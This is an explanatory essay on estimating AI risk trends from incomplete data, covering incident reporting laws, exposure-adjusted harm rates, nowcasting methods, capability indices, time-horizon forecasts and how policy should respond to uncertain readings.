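The EU's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

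Broadly, these deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company that takes two months to notice what its agent did can still report on time. The deadlines could help governments learn of incidents sooner after companies discover them, but they don't limit how long companies take to discover them.

The laws also leave out most incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The EU's rules are broader, but their definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

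None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports. In the EU, reports about high-risk systems and general-purpose models go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine them. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 2027. Governments may therefore get faster figures for the most serious incidents, while everyone else still relies mainly on the news.

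### Separating harm from use and reporting

Even a complete count would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harm recorded

An incident count can rise even when each use of a system becomes less harmful. If use triples, the harm from each use halves and the share of incidents recorded rises by a fifth, the count rises by 80% (3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.8).

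*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, tracks each of 14 themes as a share of media coverage, which removes the effect of overall growth in AI news. But a theme's share can fall while the number of people harmed rises, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

Mengesha and colleagues instead estimate exposure and harm separately. The analyst first writes a precise question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count as harm, and over what period. The next step is to estimate harm and exposure in two periods. A direct and authoritative source is best, followed by a combination of partial sources and then expert judgement. The results fall into four classes:

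| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

"Mitigating" does not mean that total harm is falling, since exposure can grow faster than the harm rate declines.

### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

In the main example, the exposure is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

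No source directly gives the weekly number of US chatbot users who show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or the share of harmful replies, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of such planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to the estimated number of weekly US users of all chatbots, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. For the share of harmful replies, they used OpenAI's tests of its own models, which suggested about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

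| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Of these, conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harmful conversations in this class increased by two thirds, but the total number of conversations in it tripled. The estimated risk per conversation therefore fell by almost half, and the class is labelled "mitigating".

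The estimates are uncertain, so Mengesha and colleagues also calculated how likely each class was. They drew random values for each figure, assuming that harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. Under these assumptions, the harm rate in 2025 could be anywhere from 0.18 to 1.7 times the 2024 rate. It fell noticeably in about 82% of draws and rose noticeably in about 14%.

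Their method treats the difference between those two percentages, a little under 70%, as the share of the result the analyst can classify. It divides this share proportionally between the two classes and counts the rest as unclassifiable. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

The result depends heavily on OpenAI's tests, because the harm figures are the exposure figures multiplied by the share of bad replies in those tests. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore an average of OpenAI's results, and nobody observed what happened to the people in these conversations. The tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. This would not affect the trend if the overestimate stayed the same, but it might have changed, for example if OpenAI trained its newer models on similar conversations. The estimate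 also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace as ChatGPT.

Annual averages also hide most of the change. On these assumptions, the share of harmful replies was still 60% in July 2025 but had fallen to 8% by October, and no month had the annual average of 33%.

### When to decline to classify

An analyst who used incident counts would reach a different answer to the same question. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six times as many incidents with three times the exposure would mean that the risk per conversation had doubled, so the class would be "escalating".

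Their rules prevent that conclusion, because the software reports insufficient evidence if either period has fewer than three full matches. This precaution is sensible here, since only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe individual people. Three others report safety tests, and three are general accounts of the problem. A language model estimated the number of harmful events in each entry. Its estimates for 2025 total between 10,014 and 110,025 events, almost all from two of the general accounts.

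The analyst should also decline to classify a trend when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, or when experts cannot agree on one. Changes of less than about 5% count as flat and add to the unclassifiable share.

Mengesha and colleagues applied these rules to AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. Reports by the telecommunications company Verizon show data breaches at large financial organisations falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But the size of the organisation was unknown in most of the sector's breaches, and the group of companies supplying data to Verizon changed between the two years. Nobody knows how many attacks failed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore declined to say whether the risk had gone up or down.

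Self-driving cars are easier to assess because US regulators have required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, and the data are public. Crashes that caused injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of "mitigating" at 91%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the mileage, which they pieced together from an industry association's estimates and Waymo's announcements of how far its cars had driven.

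## How can the present value be estimated before the data are in?

Analysts can estimate how much of the latest data is still missing, or they can use related figures that arrive sooner. Both methods produce a nowcast, an estimate of the present value made before the official or complete figure exists. Epidemiologists and economists have long relied on nowcasts, which are usually more accurate than unfinished figures taken at face value. Nowcasts tend to fail when the relationship between the early data and the final figure changes.

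### Correcting recent counts for delay

If editors' recording delays stay about the same, an analyst can use older months to estimate how many incidents are missing from recent counts. The analyst arranges the counts in a reporting triangle, a table that groups incidents by when they occurred and how much later they were recorded.

In this invented example, it is the end of September, and a database takes four months to record all of a month's incidents. Each column gives the total recorded by a certain time after the month ended.

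| Month of incident | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | After 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 36 | 68 | 91 | 100 |
| April | 50 | 86 | 107 | 120 |
| May | 46 | 77 | 99 | 110 |
| June | 52 | 91 | 117 | |
| July | 52 | 91 | | |
| August | 60 | | | |

The counts for March to May are complete and add up to 330. The database had 132 of those incidents (40%) after one month, 231 (70%) after two months and 297 (90%) after three. Dividing the newest count for each later month by the matching share gives an estimate of its eventual total.

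| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded so far | 117 | 91 | 60 |
| Share usually recorded by this age | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Estimated total | 130 | 130 | 150 |

The recorded counts almost halve between June and August, but the corrected counts rise by 15%. The first column of the triangle shows the same rise without any correction, from 52 in June and July to 60 in August.

August's estimate is much less certain than June's. Suppose each incident has the same chance *q* of reaching the database by now, independently of the others. The standard error of an estimated total *N* is then about

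√(*N*(1 − *q*) / *q*)

which is 15 incidents for August and about 4 for June. This formula treats *q* as known. If the first-month share could really be anything from 30% to 50%, August's total could be anything from 200 (60/0.3) to 120 (60/0.5). The analyst could not tell whether incidents had fallen slightly since July or risen by half.

Dividing by an even smaller share is riskier. If the database had only 5% of a month's incidents, each extra entry would add 20 to the estimate, and a month with no entries yet would get an estimate of zero. Epidemiologists reduce this problem by also using counts from neighbouring weeks. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough and colleagues, 2020), for example, combines data on past delays with the assumption that this week's number of cases is related to last week's.

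### When the delays change

A new reporting law can make the correction wrong. Suppose it makes companies report sooner, so that the database has 60% of incidents after one month instead of 40%. August's 60 entries would then represent 100 incidents, but an analyst who still uses the old share would estimate 150. The analyst would report a 15% rise since July, when incidents had actually fallen by 23%.

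A burst of media attention can have the same effect, because journalists and contributors find new cases faster. It can also bring in cases that the database would otherwise have missed, and then even the final totals for the months before and after the burst are not comparable.

Editors cause a different error when they work through old cases. If they add 70 old incidents to March, April and May, the total for those months rises from 330 to 400, and the share recorded within one month appears to drop from 40% to 33%. The estimate for August therefore rises from 150 to 182, although there is no new information about August.

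An analyst can often spot such changes by looking along the diagonals of the triangle. Entries that editors add in the same month lie on one diagonal, so a law or a clean-up of old cases affects a whole diagonal. The analyst can then estimate the shares from the newest diagonals only, but these estimates are noisier because they use fewer data.

In late 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany's governments linked restrictions to the number of people hospitalised over seven days, a figure that could take weeks or months to settle. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram et al., 2023) compared eight nowcasting methods that independent teams ran every day from November 2021 to April 2022. The methods removed much of the bias caused by reporting delays.

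Most of the German teams didn't allow enough for very long delays, though, so their estimates were slightly too low. Almost all the teams also gave ranges that were too narrow. The best method overall allowed for longer delays than the others and also used the number of new infections. For the most recent days, an average of all the teams' estimates did best.

Anyone who corrects AI incident counts could easily make the same mistake about long delays. So many entries reach the AI Incident Database late that a reporting triangle ending at three months would miss a large part of the total. Even a good correction leaves out the incidents that never reach the database.

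### Combining figures that arrive at different times

Economists estimating this quarter's GDP have no partial count to scale up, because the first official figure comes out about a month after the quarter ends. But business surveys, employment figures and industrial production come out earlier, and they tend to rise and fall with GDP. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, developed a method that combines about 200 such monthly series and updates the estimate whenever a new figure appears.

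Their dynamic factor model assumes that a few hidden factors drive most of the movement in all the series. With a single factor *f*, the value of series *i* in month *t* is

*y*ᵢ(*t*) = λᵢ*f*(*t*) + *e*ᵢ(*t*)

where λᵢ is how strongly that series moves with the factor and *e*ᵢ is noise. A second equation describes how the factor changes from month to month:

*f*(*t*) = *af*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t*)

Here *a* is how much of last month's value carries over, and *u* is an unpredictable change. A regression then converts the factor into an estimate of GDP growth.

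The model updates its estimate of the factor with a Kalman filter, a procedure that engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy signals. The filter first predicts the factor from last month's estimate. When a new figure arrives, it compares the figure with what the model expected and moves the estimate part of the way:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × surprise

If the series has been scaled so that λ = 1, the gain is

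gain = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the variance of the error in the old estimate and *R* is the variance of the noise in the new figure. This is the signal weight again, with the uncertainty of the old estimate in place of the spread of true values.

Suppose the current estimate of economic growth is 2.0%, with a standard error of 1 point. A new business survey then implies growth of 4.5%, with a standard error of 2 points. The gain is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the surprise is 2.5 points, so the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.5%. The variance falls from 1 to (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.8, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points.

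Industrial production figures come next and imply growth of 1.6%, with a standard error of 1 point. The gain is now 0.8/(0.8 + 1) = 0.44, and the surprise is 1.6 − 2.5 = −0.9, so the estimate falls to 2.1%. It falls even though the new figure implies growth, because that growth is below the model's forecast of 2.5%.

If the production figures had come out first, the final estimate would still have been 2.1%, but the survey's gain would have been 0.11 instead of 0.2. An inaccurate figure is therefore more useful when it arrives early. Giannone, Reichlin and Small likewise found that a regional business survey by the Philadelphia Fed had a large effect on the nowcast, partly because it came out before most other figures for the month.

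The filter also easily handles missing data. Because agencies publish on different days, some series have a value for the latest month and others stop one or two months earlier. The filter treats a missing value as a reading with infinite noise, so that value gets zero gain and does not change the estimate.

An important assumption is that errors in different series are mostly unrelated. If two surveys question the same firms, they may share a mistake. A filter that treated their errors as independent would count that mistake twice and report too small a margin of error.

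### How accurate are economic nowcasts?

In ordinary times, nowcasts of US GDP are fairly accurate. Since 2011, the last nowcast from the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model, made just before each official release, has differed from the first official estimate of quarterly growth by an average of about 0.8 percentage points at an annual rate. Statisticians later revise that estimate, and the model's errors relative to the final figure are probably larger.

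The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast uses a dynamic factor model, while GDPNow estimates 13 components of GDP separately and adds them up, roughly as official statisticians do. The two methods have produced very different errors in unusual quarters. The table shows each model's last nowcast before the official release, as annual growth rates.

| Quarter | New York Fed | Atlanta Fed | First official estimate |
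|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2020 | about −14% | about −32% | about −33% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 2.6% | −2.7% | −0.3% |

The New York model badly underestimated the collapse at the start of the pandemic, which was far larger than any in the data used to estimate the model. The bank suspended its nowcast in September 2021, citing the pandemic's effect on the data. Two years later, it resumed the nowcast with a new version of the model that allows for extreme values and changes in volatility.

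In early 2025 both models missed by more than two points, in opposite directions. US companies were rushing to import goods before new tariffs took effect, and traders were bringing in large amounts of gold. GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. They don't subtract most gold that people hold as an investment, but GDPNow did. The Atlanta Fed noticed the problem during the quarter and published a version without gold. Its final estimate was −1.5%, so the correction removed only about half of the error.

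The average of the two banks' nowcasts would have been almost right in 2025, but in 2020 it would have been about 10 points too high. Comparing methods is still useful because users can treat a large disagreement as a sign that something unusual may be happening, even before they know which model is wrong.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was an early indicator that had no stable connection to the quantity it was supposed to predict. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated this share from the previous day's searches.

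To build Google Flu Trends, the company's researchers compared 50 million common search terms with past CDC flu data and kept the 45 that together matched best. With so many candidates and only about a thousand data points, some terms were bound to match by chance. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rise in winter just as flu does, and the researchers had to remove them by hand.

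Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the normal flu season. Google then changed the model, but at the peak of the 2012–13 season its estimate was about twice the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

A simple projection from older CDC reports would have had an average error about a third smaller than Google's estimates had. Combining the two would have cut Google's error by more than half. The searches contained useful information, but Google's model did not correct its estimates as the official figures came in. A Kalman filter that received both series would have used each CDC report to correct its previous estimate, which was too high.

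Lazer and colleagues suggested that changes to Google's search engine were partly to blame. Google had begun to show related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led healthy people to search for flu terms more often. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Central banks are still experimenting with new data sources. In *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking*, Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026) describe how the Bank of Canada has used payments data and machine learning to nowcast the economy. They warn that such sources often lack the consistent definitions of official statistics.

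### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI capability has no official figure that arrives later, but developers and evaluators publish scores on dozens of tests. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview*. Like a dynamic factor model, the ECI uses a hidden quantity, an AI model's general capability, to explain many noisy and incomplete series of scores.

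Most of the possible scores are missing, because developers rarely run old tests on new models or new tests on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible total.

The expected score *p* of model *m* on test *b* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

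Rearranging the formula gives the capability that a single score implies:

*C* = *D* + (1/α) × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two tests, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI or 59% on WeirdML implies a capability of about 150. A score five percentage points too high would raise the implied capability by 1.3 points on ARC-AGI and 2.6 on WeirdML. Even a steep test gives little information about capability near the top of its scale, where an increase from 95% to 97% on ARC-AGI raises the implied capability by 2.5 points.

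For this reason, Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing. It publishes a 90% interval with each value. Unlike the Kalman filter, the method makes no assumption about how capability changes over time, so it cannot estimate the capability of an untested model or use the trend to moderate a surprising result.

Epoch AI notes that refitting can change an old model's estimated capability even when that model has no new scores. One reason is that the estimated difficulty of a new test, *D*, can change. When a hard test first appears, almost every model scores close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. If the estimate of *D* falls by four points once stronger models have taken the test, the capability implied by each existing score on it falls by four points too.

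The way Epoch AI fixes the scale can also change old values. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model relative to them. Suppose new results shrink the gap between the two by 5% before rescaling. Epoch AI still sets that gap to 20 points, so a model that was 40 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now about 42 points above it (40/0.95).

Published scores for two models have changed by two or three points. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October 2026, the scores were 169 and 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The changes may come from new results for these two models, from new tests or from both.

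A three-point revision is large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so three points equal about two and a half months of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that basis, a three-point revision would change a predicted time horizon by about 50%.

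A single score also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than the index predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models did better than predicted on the image test. Lee's figures for software engineering alone put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, by 167 to 164. The models with the highest scores are not necessarily ready to replace staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

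Developers can also train models to do well on popular tests, which would change the link between scores and capability much as Google's search suggestions changed the link between searches and flu. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than others. Epoch AI runs its own tests, which helps when developers publish only their best results but doesn't fully solve the problem of models being trained for the tests.

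### Forecasting from the trend

The simplest way to estimate the result for a model that hasn't been measured is to extend the trend from earlier models. In January 2026, the longest time horizon recorded on METR's software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra predicted that month that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours.

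Steady growth from five hours to 24 would have put a model released in early February at about 6.6 hours. METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, nearly twice as long. In March, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast was much too conservative, and raised it to a guess of more than 100 hours.

The measurement alone did not justify such a large change, because METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 included the forecast of 6.6 hours. The measurement was 0.86 doublings above that forecast, and METR's usual error is about one doubling. If the forecast for February had a standard error of half a doubling, a Kalman update would give the new measurement a weight (the gain) of 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The estimate would then have risen by only 0.17 doublings, from 6.6 to 7.4 hours.

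But Cotra had other evidence. AI agents had already completed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. The simple update also assumes that the growth rate is known. A surprisingly high reading may mean that growth has sped up, which makes a much bigger difference ten months later than today. A better filter would estimate both the current level and the growth rate, and adjust both after each surprise.

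Later evidence favours Cotra's second guess. METR estimated in November that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 96 hours by the end of December.

### Predicting a time horizon from other test scores

Analysts can also use a new model's scores on other tests, which developers often publish on the day of release. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The line explained 85% of the variation among models left out of the fit. The median for individual tests with enough data was 62%.

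A close fit to past models doesn't guarantee good predictions. Aigazine reported that Epoch AI used the ECI in December 2025 to predict the time horizons of three recent models. The table compares those predictions with METR's later figures.

| Model | Predicted from the ECI, hours | METR's figure, hours | METR's 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.3 to 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 14.4 |
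| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 to 10.7 |

The model with the highest prediction had the lowest measured horizon, and the prediction for Opus 4.5 was about half of METR's figure. Two of the three predictions were inside METR's intervals and the third was just outside, so noise in METR's measurements could explain much of the difference. But the errors also fit Ho and colleagues' finding that Anthropic's models tend to do better on software tasks like METR's than their general capability suggests.

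When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, METR had not yet published a time horizon for it. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated the horizon at about 16 hours by calculating an index like the ECI from developers' own test scores and comparing it with METR's horizons for 14 recent models.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* instead used Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal tests, and estimated a time horizon of 40.3 hours. The post's author, a statistical consultant, read the index values off a chart Anthropic had published.

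| Source | 50% time horizon, hours | 80% time horizon, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, straight line | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Donahue, curved line | 16.1 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's index, first estimate | 40.3 | 5.5 |
| Anthropic's index, recalculated | 33.8 | 4.6 |
| METR, early version of the model | above 16 | 3.1 |

The recalculated estimate came after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that the company computed its index for that launch from 11 tests instead of 25, and that all the values on its chart shifted slightly. The shift alone cut the estimate for Mythos Preview by 16%, although the model had not changed.

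METR's result cannot show which estimate of the 50% horizon was better, because both estimates were above 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could measure reliably. The 80% horizon was within that range, and Donahue's straight line gave the closest estimate of it.

Even that comparison may be unfair, because METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while both predictions used scores from the version Anthropic announced in April. The UK AI Security Institute found that two such versions scored substantially differently on some cybersecurity tests, so the higher estimates could be right for the later version. GDP forecasters can measure their errors within weeks, but there is no comparable measurement for checking the predictions about this model.

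Donahue's calculations also show that a good fit can mislead when a new model is outside the range of past ones. The line used for the 16-hour estimate was typically off by only 9–11% when tested on models left out of the fit. But six curve shapes, fitted to a larger set of 19 models, gave estimates from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The curves mostly agree within the range of the data and diverge beyond it, and Mythos Preview scored about 10 points above the highest-scoring model in the set.

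The index value was also doubtful. Donahue found that developers overstate their test scores by about one percentage point on average, and that an index based on their own scores is 6 to 11 points higher than one based on independent tests. Nine index points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so mixing the two kinds of scores could change a prediction by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.3. Anthropic acknowledged that few tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's capability precisely.

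### Detecting a change of pace

A nowcast may matter most when progress suddenly speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect this in simulated data where capability growth doubled at a known date. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and raised an alarm if the second was steep enough compared with the first. With moderate noise, the method usually detected the change within two or three months.

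The method also raised false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose an acceleration happens in 10% of the periods an analyst examines, and the method never misses one. Only about 23% of its alarms would then be correct, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38) = 0.23. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it with other evidence to decide what to investigate.

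On real data, the method found a breakpoint in spring 2024. On the paper's original scale, capability grew by 0.35 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.69 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. The threshold for an alarm was 2 times, so the method would not have raised one. METR's time horizons showed a similar change in 2024, which makes it more likely that the acceleration was real, but the two measures include some of the same AI models and may share errors.

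## How strongly should policy respond to an uncertain reading?

Policymakers should usually respond fully to their best estimate of a risk, which means responding less than fully to a surprising reading. They should do less if they are unsure what their actions will achieve or if the actions will take effect too late. But if too little protection would do much more harm than too much, as with the most serious AI risks, they should do more than the best estimate alone would justify.

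These results apply to responses that come in degrees. An AI company can test its models every month instead of every quarter, review more of what they do, or give a few hundred people access to a new model before everyone else. Choices with only two options, such as whether to publish a model's weights, raise different problems.

### Acting on the best estimate

Let *x* be the true level of risk and *u* the level of protection, on a scale where the right amount of protection is *u* = *x*. Suppose the loss from a mismatch is its square, (*x* − *u*)². Policymakers don't know *x*, but they have a best estimate, *x̂*, whose error has variance *v*. Their average loss is

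(*x̂* − *u*)² + *v*

Policymakers can't change *v* by choosing a different *u*, so the best choice is *u* = *x̂*, however uncertain the estimate is. Economists call this result certainty equivalence, because policymakers act as if the estimate were certain. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, traces it to work by Herbert Simon and Henri Theil in the 1950s.

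Noise still affects how much protection should change, but only through its effect on the estimate. With a signal weight of 0.8, a reading 5 points above average raises the estimate by only 4 points, so protection should rise by 4 points.

Svensson and Woodford's *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy* (2003) showed that certainty equivalence also holds when people's behaviour depends on what they expect the central bank to do. In their example, the bank observes inflation exactly but has only a noisy measure of potential output. It responds to its best estimate of the output gap as it would to the true gap. As the measure gets noisier, the bank reduces the measure's weight in the estimate towards zero and relies on inflation to estimate potential output. Orphanides had argued from the experience of the 1970s that central banks should disregard uncertain figures for the gap. Svensson and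 Woodford replied that a bank should disregard a bad measure of the gap but keep responding to its best estimate of the gap.

Swanson (2000) argues in *On Signal Extraction and Non-Certainty-Equivalence in Optimal Monetary Policy Rules* that when one indicator becomes noisier, policymakers should generally respond more to the others. Suppose a company estimates a risk from three inputs with independent and equally large errors: its own earlier estimate, a capability score and an incident rate. Each gets a weight of one third. If the typical error in the capability score doubles, its weight falls to one ninth and the other two weights rise to four ninths. Swanson also noted that policymakers don't need to discount a figure whose revisions are news, meaning that they reflect information that wasn't available when the figure was first released.

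A policy based on the best estimate changes gradually because that estimate combines new readings with old ones. *On the optimal monetary policy response to noisy indicators* (Aoki, 2003) found that noise in inflation and output figures justifies some caution and leads a central bank to change interest rates gradually. An outsider who saw only the raw figures could mistake these gradual changes for reluctance to act.

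Certainty equivalence depends on several assumptions. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists a linear economy, a policymaker who knows how that economy works, and a quadratic loss, which grows with the square of the miss and treats a miss in either direction as equally bad.

Policymakers also need to know how noisy their indicator is. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) gives a formula for when they don't know this. The example with a signal weight of 0.8 assumed that the errors had a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average error variance is 1.25 rather than 1, and the best weight falls to 0.76.

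Policy is also harder to set when the people it affects know more than the policymaker, as AI companies know more about their models than governments do. Svensson and Woodford (2001), in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy under Asymmetric Information*, found that policymakers should still act on their best estimate as if it were certain, but can no longer work out the estimate before choosing the policy. For example, a regulator might treat a delayed release as a sign that a model is dangerous, but the strength of that sign depends on how the company expects the regulator to respond.

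### When the effect of acting is uncertain

A policymaker may know the size of a risk but not how much a safeguard will reduce it, and better data on the risk would not help with that. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) showed that uncertainty about a policy's effect changes the best policy even when losses are quadratic.

Suppose policymakers want to reduce a risk by *y*\*. Each unit of action, *u*, reduces it by *b* on average, but the true effect varies around *b* with a standard deviation of *s*. The average loss is

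(*y*\* − *bu*)² + *s*²*u*²

The second term grows with *u*, so a larger response makes the outcome less predictable. Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives

*u* = *by*\* / (*b*² + *s*²)

If *s* is zero, this is the full response, *y*\*/*b*. With *b* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, it is *y*\*/1.25, or 80% of the full response. The remaining 20% would bring the average outcome closer to the goal, but the added unpredictability would outweigh this. The Banque de France illustrates the idea with a remark Jerome Powell made as chair of the Federal Reserve, that doctors unsure of a medicine's strength should start with a smaller dose.

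The discount for uncertain effects comes on top of the discount for noise. If the signal weight is also 0.8, the best response is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of what it would be if the reading and the safeguard's effect were both certain. A better test of the model would raise the signal weight, while a trial of the safeguard would reduce *s*. If the trial cut *s* from 0.5 to 0.2, policymakers should respond to 96% of their best estimate instead of 80%.

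Brainard's result is about the total size of the response. Policymakers can also spread a response of any size over time. Swanson notes that uncertainty about several effects at once can make the best response stronger or weaker, and that several studies found the change to be small in practice.

Applying the formula to AI requires deciding what counts as the action. If the action is adding safeguards, uncertainty about their effects is a reason to add fewer. If it is releasing a model, uncertainty about the effects of release is a reason to release it to fewer people. A company probably knows more about what extra review of a new model will do than about what millions of new users will do, so Brainard's argument supports staged access more than it supports weak safeguards.

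### When action comes late

A response of the right size can still do harm if it takes effect after the problem has passed. Milton Friedman set out the condition for avoiding this in a formal analysis from the early 1950s. Forder and Monnery suggest in *Why did Milton Friedman win the Nobel Prize?* that this analysis was his most important contribution to the theory of stabilisation policy.

Let *X* be the ups and downs that would occur without the policy, and *P* the ups and downs that the policy adds. Their standard deviations are σ*x* and σ*p*, and the correlation between them is ρ. The variance of the result is

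var(*X* + *P*) = σ*x*² + σ*p*² + 2ρσ*x*σ*p*

The policy makes things steadier only if this is less than σ*x*², which requires

ρ < −σ*p* / (2σ*x*)

If the policy's effects are as widely spread as the original disturbances, the correlation ρ between them must be below −0.5 for the policy to reduce the variance. A policy can therefore push in the right direction more often than not and still increase the variance. With equal spreads and a correlation of −0.3, the variance rises by 40%. At that correlation, the best policy is a weaker one whose effects have a spread of −ρσ*x*, or 30% of the spread of the disturbances, which reduces the variance by 9%.

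Noise and delay both weaken the correlation. Suppose policymakers offset a fraction *g* of each reading. The signal weight is *k*, and *r* is the correlation between the disturbance when they measure it and the disturbance when their action takes effect. Friedman's condition then becomes

*g* < 2*rk*

and the best response is *g* = *rk*. Without a delay, *r* is 1 and the best response is the signal weight itself. With *k* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, offsetting 40% of each reading reduces the variance by 20%, but offsetting all of it increases the variance by 25%.

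Peston (1972), in *Correlation Between Targets and Instruments*, distinguished a policy that makes fluctuations larger from one that makes a stable system unstable. Suppose half of any excess risk disappears each month without intervention, and policymakers also subtract 1.6 times last month's excess. An excess of 10 becomes −11 the next month (10 × 0.5 − 10 × 1.6), then 12.1, and the swings keep growing.

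Friedman's analysis fits temporary surges in AI incidents well. If a company moves staff to deal with a surge that appeared in the data three months late, it may be neglecting a newer problem by the time they start work. AI capability, by contrast, keeps rising, so a late response to it is too small rather than misdirected. The company should design a safeguard for the level of capability it expects when the safeguard is ready. If a safeguard takes three months to build and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the company should design it for a model with a horizon about 1.8 times today's longest.

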